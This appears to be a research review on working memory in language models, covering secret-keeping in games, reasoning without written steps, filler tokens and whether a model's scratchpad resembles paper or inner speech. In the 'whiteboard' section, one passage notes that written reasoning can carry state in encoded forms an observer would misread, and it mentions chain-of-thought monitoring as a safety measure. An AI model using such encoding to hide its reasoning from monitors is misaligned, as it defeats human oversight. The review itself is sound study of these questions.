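Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tried to prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model with access only to the public conversation can't keep a secret consistently. Suppose the model is hosting a game of Hangman and has shown the pattern _ A _ E. The word could be GAME or LAKE. If the player guesses K, the right reply depends on the word, but the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases. The reply therefore can't be right in both.

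The proof is sound for a host whose word could have been different while the conversation stayed the same. It doesn't rule out a model that always plays as if the word were LAKE. Such a model would be consistent, and a player who didn't know it always did this couldn't tell what the word was. A model could even vary its word between games by deriving it from the random wording of its first reply.

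In practice, ordinary chat models don't seem to do either. Baldelli and colleagues stopped games partway through and continued each one in several separate copies. In the first copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues so far. A consistent host would say yes only to the word revealed in the first copy. Ordinary chat models of all sizes failed this test, and so did systems that search a store of earlier conversation. They also failed when they played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose.

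In Hangman, reasoning models could choose a word in their scratchpad, but standard chat interfaces discard that text after each reply. When Baldelli and colleagues gave models a private note that they could update every turn and read on the next, their answers became consistent. The failures therefore seem to come from having nowhere to keep the word, not from an inability to follow the rules.

In Huang and colleagues' second game, the model secretly chooses one of 60 objects and compares it with others, for example by saying whether it is heavier than an elephant. The game continues until no object fits all the answers or the model has answered 250 questions. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o did better, and Huang and colleagues also tried giving it some help:

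| Extra information for GPT-4o | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| The correct order of the objects by size, weight and so on | 3.0% |
| The chosen object, repeated with every question | 21.0% |
| Both | 27.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the object in mind. The table doesn't support this very well, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in almost three-quarters of games when it could read both the object and the correct order. A single wrong answer can end a game. If every wrong answer did, an error rate of 0.5% per question would produce the result in the last row of the table, and 0.8% would produce the result in the first. Many of the failures may therefore be ordinary mistakes of comparison. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* reports that in a similar game of 20 questions, the models' secret targets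 shifted from turn to turn unless the target was in the context.

The third task was a magic trick in which the model had to change an imaginary list of numbers step by step. Here is how it works for someone who starts with 3, 8, 5 and 2:

| Instruction | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Think of four numbers | 3 8 5 2 |
| Repeat them | 3 8 5 2 3 8 5 2 |
| Move the first to the end | 8 5 2 3 8 5 2 3 |
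| Put the first three somewhere in the middle | 3 8 8 5 2 5 2 3 |
| Set the first aside | 8 8 5 2 5 2 3 |
| Put the first somewhere in the middle | 8 5 8 2 5 2 3 |
| Throw away the first two | 8 2 5 2 3 |
| Move the first to the end, seven times | 5 2 3 8 2 |
| Throw away the second, then move the first to the end, four times | 3 |

The last number always matches the one set aside. Of the 11 models scored on answering directly, the largest LLaMA model did best, naming a matching pair in 26% of trials, and nine were below 6%. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o3-mini in 97%, but o4-mini in only 36%.

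The reasoning models didn't need to hold anything silently, because they could invent four numbers at the end and work through all the instructions in writing. Huang and colleagues accept this and describe the reasoning text as a scratchpad. The low scores are harder to interpret, since a model could have passed by naming the same number twice. They show that the models neither followed the list nor saw how the trick worked, but they don't show which part of the list the models lost.

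### Solving problems without written steps

Models have much less trouble with information given to them. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* points out that the context preserves whatever a model has read, which removes most of the limits of storage alone. Limits may remain when the model has to manipulate the information, as people do when they repeat digits in reverse.

A model that manipulates information without writing it down has to pass interim results up through its layers. If it is asked where the writer of *Hamlet* was born, early layers identify Shakespeare and later ones use that result to find his birthplace, according to studies that Pan and colleagues review. Biran and others found in 2024 that many errors on such questions occurred because the first result appeared too late, leaving too few layers to use it. They corrected some of these errors by copying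 the activations from a later layer into an earlier one and running the rest of the network again.

A model can answer correctly without going through the interim result, because it may have learned to associate *Hamlet* directly with Stratford. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts were unavailable.

Problems are harder to solve without writing anything down when more of their steps depend on earlier ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares mathematics problems of different serial depths in three open models, two Qwen and one Llama. Accuracy fell steadily with depth when the models wrote no steps, but hardly changed when they did. On the deepest problems, written steps raised accuracy by 50 to 75 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger Qwen model got 39.9%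 right without written steps and the smaller one 23.1%. This is roughly what we would expect if the larger model can do more steps in a single run, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

These models are fairly small, and the best models can do much more. *Think Fast* (2026) measures this with a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the same researchers, describes tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions. The researchers used prompts and restrictions on the answer format to stop the models from reasoning in writing first. The human times are for people with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times were measured, and a language model estimated the others.

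In June 2026, the best models had a horizon of just over three minutes. It had doubled about once a year, roughly half as fast as the horizon of models that can write their steps. The researchers projected about seven minutes for 2028 and 28 minutes for 2030, with very wide ranges.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, seems to have passed the first of these figures. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly all the questions right, leaving few hard enough to show its limit. But the UK AI Security Institute reportedly arrived at 30 minutes using only mathematics questions. Astra's improvement was especially clear on tasks that require serial reasoning, including one in which each fact the model looks up determines what it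 must look up next.

A long horizon doesn't show that a model carries many interim results. *Think Fast* also measured difficulty by the number of tokens o3-mini needs to solve a problem, and three minutes corresponded to about 1,500 tokens. A network with a fixed stack of layers can't go through 1,500 dependent steps in one run. Either most of those tokens weren't necessary steps, or the newer models use a different method, such as recalling a known result or working on several parts at once. Some answers were also longer than one token, so the model could use the beginning of its answer to work out the rest, as it can with a sum written units digit first.

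### Reading the question twice

Repeating a question in the prompt can help a model that has to answer immediately, as Redwood Research found with Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics problems. The repetition resembles rehearsal, but it isn't needed to keep the question from fading, because the model can still read the first copy.

Leviathan and colleagues (2025) argue that repeating a prompt helps because a model can't read ahead. Suppose a prompt lists 20 people with their ages and then asks who is the second oldest. The model computes the activations for all 20 people before it reaches the question, so those activations can't depend on the question. If the whole prompt is repeated, the second copy of the list comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when it processes the list again.

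If repeating a list worked like rehearsal, by preventing fading, it should matter more after a long delay. If it helps because of the order of the text, it should matter less when the question comes before the list, since the model can then use the question to pick out the relevant items the first time through.

But repeating the problem also gives the model more positions at which to compute, and this may be the more important effect in some tasks. When Redwood Research instead followed the problem with meaningless text, such as a count from 1 upwards, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. If the model gained mainly from rereading the problem after seeing how it ends, the numbers should have helped less than the repetition. A reader commented on Redwood Research's post that meaningless text should be useless before the problem, because the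 model can't use later text when it computes at those positions.

### Meaningless tokens

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to use filler dots in place of written steps. With the dots, the models could solve artificial problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately, such as looking for three items in a list that add up to zero, where the checks can run in parallel. But the models learned to use the dots only with very specific training. The results show that a token can be useful without any content of its own, though they don't show that content is irrelevant when each step needs the previous result. Merrill and Sabharwal's later theorem about blank tokens makes the same distinction between parallel and sequential problems.

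Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests, but they left open whether larger models would. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many now do. It tests 13 models on arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers, using a count from 1 to 100 as filler before the answer. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained the most. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the multiplications right without filler and 100% with it. GLM-5 showed no reliable improvement on either task.

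The benefit seems narrow. *Think Fast* found that filler made a negligible difference for the vast majority of its combinations of models and tests. Filler may suit arithmetic unusually well because a model can work out several partial products at once, whereas many other questions depend on knowledge that extra positions can't supply.

### Memory blocks

Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, trained models to use blank tokens as a workspace. Their method, Reasoning in Memory, adds a fixed series of "memory blocks" after the question, each with two memory tokens between an opening and a closing marker. The blocks are the same for every question, so the model can process them all in one run, and any information they hold must be in their activations.

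Training has two stages. In the first, the model is given a question whose solution has several written steps, and it gets one block for each step. After each block, it has to predict the next step without access to the earlier written steps. In the second stage, there are always eight blocks, and the model has to give the final answer after each one.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems the models solved. For comparison, it includes Coconut, a method that feeds activations from a network's later layers back in as input in place of written tokens.

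| Model | Answer only | Memory blocks | Coconut | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4 | 33.6 | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9 | 42.1 | 36.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2 | 48.8 | 41.3 | 66.9 |

The blocks added almost nothing to the time before the answer began, about 16 milliseconds for the middle model. Coconut took 108 milliseconds and written steps took 420. Unlike the blocks, Coconut gives the model extra serial depth, so its lower scores suggest that depth wasn't what limited these models, or that they didn't learn to use it well. Written steps remained the most accurate method, by 18 points in the largest model.

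Aichberger and Hochreiter argue that the first stage forces the model to keep interim results in the blocks. This is plausible, but the model also has the question as input when it predicts each step, so it may be able to recompute the earlier results. They also found that the blocks' activations were similar across questions before training and differed afterward. This shows that the blocks contain information about the question, but not that they contain interim results.

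After the second stage, the 1B model's accuracy also stayed at about 43% across a wide range of block counts and sizes. If each block held a separate interim result, removing some should have lowered accuracy more. The training itself may explain part of the improvement, because the models in the "answer only" column never saw the written solutions. Someone could test this by training a model on the same steps and then removing the blocks altogether. Copying a block's activations from one question into another, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots, would show whether the answer changes with the value in the block.

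## Which human case does a model's scratchpad most resemble?

A scratchpad is most like pencil and paper, provided that the person holding the pencil can't remember their own progress. Inner speech and notation are worse comparisons overall, but each explains something that the comparison with paper leaves out. The table sets the four side by side:

| | Silent rehearsal | Pencil and paper | A good notation | A model's scratchpad |
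|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the value? | In a memory that each repetition renews | In the mark | In the marks and their arrangement | In the token, from which the model can recompute the rest |
| Does it fade? | Yes, within seconds | No | No | No, but the model may fail to find it |
| What limits capacity? | How much a person can repeat before it fades | Space, and the time needed to write and look | What the reader has learned to see | The length of the context, and how reliably attention picks the right token |
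| Do errors persist? | Yes, if the person rehearses them | Until somebody corrects them | Some forms rule certain errors out | Yes, and the model can usually only add a correction |
| Does the form do part of the work? | A little: short, different-sounding words are easier | Only through the notation | Yes | Yes, especially the order |

Anything on paper is in some notation, so paper and notation aren't alternatives. The paper column covers what any legible record does, and the notation column covers what a good layout adds.

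### Keeping, finding and correcting

Writing down a carried digit saves a person from having to keep rehearsing it. The essay *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* draws the usual analogy between a model's scratchpad and paper, where a number you have written down "becomes the paper's responsibility". The experiments with altered numbers and cleared contexts support this analogy.

Tokens don't fade either, though models can get worse at using them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total and replied with the new total, so the conversation was a kind of scratchpad with one interim result per turn. Even when the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with correct ones, the models were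 less accurate at turn 100 than at the beginning.

The total the model needed was in the previous reply, so distance can't explain any difficulty in using it. But by then the dictionary was a hundred turns back and the conversation contained a hundred similar totals, either of which could have led the model to the wrong number. A person with a long page of written calculations has the same trouble, whereas someone repeating a number in their head forgets the number itself.

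Space rarely limits a scratchpad. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) tested three models that accept about a million tokens. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, had to find certain links in a network described by a text about a quarter of that length. It answered only 29.2% of questions exactly right, even though the whole description was in its context. By comparison, the rehearsal loop seems to be full after about four letters.

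Mistakes last both on paper and in a scratchpad, but a person can erase one from paper. A model with an ordinary scratchpad can only write a correction further down and then has to use the right version. Sinha and colleagues also found that models made more new mistakes when more wrong totals were put into the conversation, an effect that errors don't obviously have on people. Their scoring allowed for inherited errors by counting a reply as right if the model had correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

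Their explanation is that models learn to continue text in a likely way, and a text full of errors makes another error likely. So the page serves as an example as well as a record. Someone who can add has no such reason to get the next sum wrong after seeing several wrong ones. Larger models were no less affected, but models trained to reason in writing before each reply were unaffected. However, the errors were in earlier replies, and errors within a single scratchpad may have a different effect.

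### A whiteboard and no memory

*State over Tokens* gives the fullest argument that written steps are the state of a process. Levy and colleagues ask you to imagine being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board, think, and add one word. You continue until you have written the solution.

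You would probably write down intermediate results. You might do several calculations in your head and record only the last, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. In the analogy, you are the model, the words are its tokens, and the ten seconds stand for the limited computation in one run.

Turing's forgetful worker is in much the same position as the whiteboard user, but he replaces his note at every sitting, and the note explains what to do next. A language model is more like the whiteboard user, who never erases anything and has to work out what to do from a growing list of words. This arrangement also makes it easier for an observer to misread the board.

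Levy and colleagues illustrate the misreading with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems. It starts with C₀ = 1, and each later number comes from all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

The first five are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. The sixth is

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

A process that writes one number at a time needs the first five to calculate the sixth. But somebody who saw only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42" wouldn't learn how the process calculated 42, because the list leaves out the multiplications.

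A process could also work out two numbers in each run and write only the second, recomputing the missing ones when it needs them. Its list would be 1, 5, 42. (Levy and colleagues print 1, 2, 5, which doesn't follow from their rule.) Or it could add ten to every number before writing it and subtract ten after reading it. The list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the process would subtract ten from the last number to report 42. An observer would assume that the numbers on the board were the ones the process had computed, and would be wrong about all of them.

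These examples show that a text can work as state without being a complete or readable account of the calculation, but they don't show that models use private codes. In Zhu and colleagues' multiplications, the digits had their ordinary meaning, though the model had learned from examples written that way. Levy and colleagues raise the possibility that training on large amounts of ordinary language inclines models to use words in their usual sense. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on written reasoning serving as working memory, since a monitor could then read the reasoning behind difficult misbehaviour.

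### Does anything else carry over?

Levy and colleagues think the word "scratchpad" is misleading because people use scratch paper to supplement the memory in their heads, while a model's tokens are "the sole carrier of state between cycles".

The obvious objection is that software normally caches the activations from earlier runs and reuses them instead of reprocessing the old tokens. Strictly speaking, then, the cache is what usually carries over, and Boman lists it as a separate store from the token history.

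Levy and colleagues reply that the cache contains nothing the model couldn't recompute from the tokens. In a shorter version of their argument, they add that you would match a real model in the whiteboard story only if you reread the board from the beginning before each ten-second period, trying to predict each word as you went. This would bring back the thinking that led to every word.

Someone who gets all their earlier thinking back at the start of each interval has lost very little. They don't need to write down a value they worked out while reading the board, because they will work it out again next time without using any of their ten seconds. The values that Brauer and colleagues found at the positions of meaningless dots are of this kind.

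So Levy and colleagues are right that the tokens are enough to continue from, but that doesn't mean each step gets its information only from what the words say. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the tokens alone and the tokens with the cache are informationally equivalent, but keeping the cache saves the model from having to rebuild it.

The claim that text is the sole carrier of a model's state is strongest for information that the text doesn't determine. In the guessing game, a person can keep a freely chosen number in mind, but a model has nowhere to keep one that it hasn't written. A person who does half a sum on paper may also remember a carry they never wrote, even if the marks on the page fit more than one carry. A model can't do this, because its unwritten memory contains only what follows from its text.

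This is a good reason to use the word "scratchpad" carefully, but not to abandon it. The word can misleadingly suggest someone with a good memory who jots down an occasional digit. A model is more like a person who has to write down anything they couldn't work out again from what is already on the page.

### The case for inner speech

The case for inner speech starts from the fact that a model writes its steps in language, one word after another, and then uses them itself. The philosopher Buckner suggests in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that language models could play the part in a larger artificial system that inner speech plays in a person.

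Buckner draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that young children talk aloud to themselves while they do things, later mutter or whisper, and eventually speak silently. If silent speech serves the same function as talking aloud, a model's scratchpad can be compared to inner speech even though its words are visible. The scratchpad would correspond to the earlier stage, when the child talks aloud.

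Inner speech also does more than store things. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Buckner follows, lists six uses of language in thinking, including memory, directing attention and coordinating plans. Much of what models write fits the other uses better than it fits memory. For example, people are more likely to say "now the tens" to themselves than to write it down.

Buckner's examples include Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. In a simulated task, a person told it to move all the blocks into bowls of a different colour. The language model wrote a goal for each block, such as "yellow block in blue bowl", and then the first action. Other programs described the scene in words and reported whether each action had worked. All of this text went into the model's prompt, and the process repeated until the blocks were in place.

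The text directed the robot much as inner speech may direct a person. But as a memory it worked like a written record, because it stayed in the prompt as a list of goals and completed actions that nobody had to keep repeating.

Rehearsal becomes a better analogy when software regularly deletes old text. In Aghajohari and colleagues' main experiment, a result from the middle of the working survived a reset only if it appeared in the last 4,000 tokens, so the model had to keep repeating anything it still needed. Suppose it has n results to keep and needs d tokens to copy each one. If it copies them round and round and writes nothing else, it can keep them all provided that

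n × d ≤ 4,000

This rule has the same form as the one for the phonological loop, but it counts tokens instead of seconds. If each result takes ten tokens, the model can keep 400 results. Unlike items in the loop, tokens don't weaken before the software deletes them, but the model still has to repeat its results to keep them. In an ordinary scratchpad nothing is deleted, so copying a result may make it easier to find but isn't needed to preserve it.

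In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, Mann and Gregory (2024) asked instead whether a model talks to itself silently. They defined inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. They tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with questions that a person would normally answer by first saying something in their head.

For example, they asked the model for only the last word of the answer it would otherwise have given. Asked who first walked on the moon, it replied "Armstrong". But when they asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", it replied "Bells". A person would silently go through "Dashing through the snow, in a one-horse open" and then say "sleigh". The model also recognised that "dog" and "log" rhyme, but denied that "shorten" rhymes with the made-up word "lorten". It explained that the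 two words have different vowel sounds, but gave both sounds as "o".

Mann and Gregory found the evidence mixed at best, and they were very reluctant to attribute inner speech to a system they knew to be an advanced form of autocomplete, however well it talked. The successes are easy to explain without inner speech, since a model can associate the moon with Armstrong without first producing "Neil".

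The failure with "Jingle Bells" is more useful for the comparison with scratchpads. If the model had been free to write the line out, the words before "sleigh" would have been in its context, making the last word much easier to produce. Writing would have helped the model as silent recitation helps a person. This is probably the best argument for the analogy, but it doesn't favour inner speech over paper, because a person can also find the word by writing the line down.

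Two other findings count against inner speech as the closest match. People confuse letters such as B and P in memory because they hold them as sounds, and there is no obvious reason for a scratchpad to have this weakness. Repeating an irrelevant word such as "the" also tends to harm people's memory, whereas some models do arithmetic better with a meaningless count before the answer.

### The same notes in a different place

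The comparison with notation depends on whether the form of the text changes the work the model has to do. Zou and Tang give the clearest evidence that it can, because they kept the notes the same and changed only where the model read them.

How much you have to remember during a task can depend on when you get the information. Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups. If you know where the ball starts, you only have to follow one cup, and recording which of the five places it is in takes three bits. If you learn where the ball started only after the shuffling, you have to remember where all the cups went. There are 120 possible arrangements, so recording the right one takes seven bits.

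Zou and Tang prove that the gap can be much larger. If the starting state takes b bits to record, a process that knows it in advance needs b bits of memory. In the worst case, one that learns it afterwards needs

b × 2ᵇ

With four possible states, b is 2, so the process needs either two bits or eight. The proof applies to a process that reads its input only once. A model can look back at earlier text, though it can't read ahead, so the theorem is only a rough guide to what might happen in a model.

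The experiment used each model's own reasoning from five earlier attempts at a problem. Zou and Tang put this text either before or after the long passage that the model had to read, with the question always at the end. In one task, the passage listed the links in a network, and the model had to find which points led directly to a given one. These are the percentages that DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got exactly right:

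| What the model read, in order | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Network, question | 29.2% |
| Network, question, then both again | 50.0% |
| Notes, question | 43.8% |
| Network, notes, question | 43.0% |
| Notes, network, question | 81.8% |
| Notes on a different problem, network, question | 14.2% |

Moving the notes from after the network to before it nearly doubled the score. The two texts contain the same information, so this closely resembles the difference between Larkin and Simon's list and their diagram. The second row shows that rereading accounts for some of the gain, but not most of it. Notes on another problem made the model worse, so simply having some reasoning at the beginning didn't help. Across three models and three sets of tasks, putting the notes first gave the better score in 26 of 27 comparisons, though many of the differences were much smaller.

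A layout helps a person mainly because of what they can see at a glance. It helps the model for the same reason that reading a prompt twice does, because only notes that come before the network in the text can affect how the model represents each link. A person can write notes anywhere on the page, read them, and then look at the problem again.

An ordinary scratchpad comes after the problem, so it doesn't get this benefit unless the model reads the problem again. Its form can still matter in other ways, as the digit-order experiments showed. But shortening "digit 4, carry 2" to "4 2" made little difference to Zhu and colleagues' models, so a change that looks large to a person may not matter to a model. Notation therefore helps explain why one scratchpad works better than another, but not why a model needs to write anything at all.

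### Taking the problem away

Furst and Hitch's students needed the inner voice mainly when the numbers disappeared from the screen. The problem a model is given normally stays in its context, so the model is like the students who could see the numbers throughout. If the comparison is right, the scratchpad mainly stores interim results, not the problem itself. This is an inference from experiments on people, and confirming it would require testing models.

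The students who could see the numbers could manage without the inner voice partly because they wrote each answer digit as they got it, but a model that can't write may fail even with the whole problem in view. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add even four numbers from the dictionary in one turn without written steps, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. A model may be unable to use an interim result because it appears too late in the stack of layers, not because it has faded.

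A matching experiment would independently vary whether the problem stays available and whether the model can write. Sinha and colleagues' task would suit this well, with all the words given in one list. The running total is the interim result, and the words still to be added are the unused part of the problem. In half of the trials, the software would delete the list and the dictionary when the model was halfway through the words. When the model wasn't allowed to write, it would get the same number of dots instead, so that it had as many positions at which to compute.

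If the scratchpad normally holds only interim results, the outcomes should look like this:

| | Model writes steps | Dots in place of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stays | Accurate | Poor on long lists |
| Problem disappears halfway | Poor, unless the model has copied the numbers it still needs | Guessing |

The result would depend on how the software deletes the problem. If it recomputed the activations from the remaining text, the dots would contain no trace of the list, and the last cell would only check that the deletion had worked. If it kept the activations already computed at the dots and only blocked access to the problem, the model might still do better than guessing, which would show that it had carried forward something it never wrote.

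The most informative comparison would be between a model trained to write only the running total at each step and one trained to also copy the numbers still to be added, much as Nye and colleagues' layout copies the remaining digits on every line. The two should do about equally well while the problem remains visible. Once it is removed, only the model that copies the remaining numbers should be able to continue. It would also be worth warning some models that the problem will be removed. People remember more when they know they will lose access to the original, and a model that could plan for this should start copying the problem into its notes.

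Zou and Tang's results come close to one part of this experiment, and at first they seem to go against the inference. When the notes came last, the model did about as well without the network (43.8% right) as with it (43.0%). But the notes came from five completed attempts, so they probably contained proposed answers as well as interim results. Taking the most common of those five answers would have given only 31.0%, so the model must have got something more from the reasoning. It could also write new steps in both conditions. Deleting the problem halfway through a first attempt would avoid the main difficulty, because the notes wouldn't yet contain an answer to copy.
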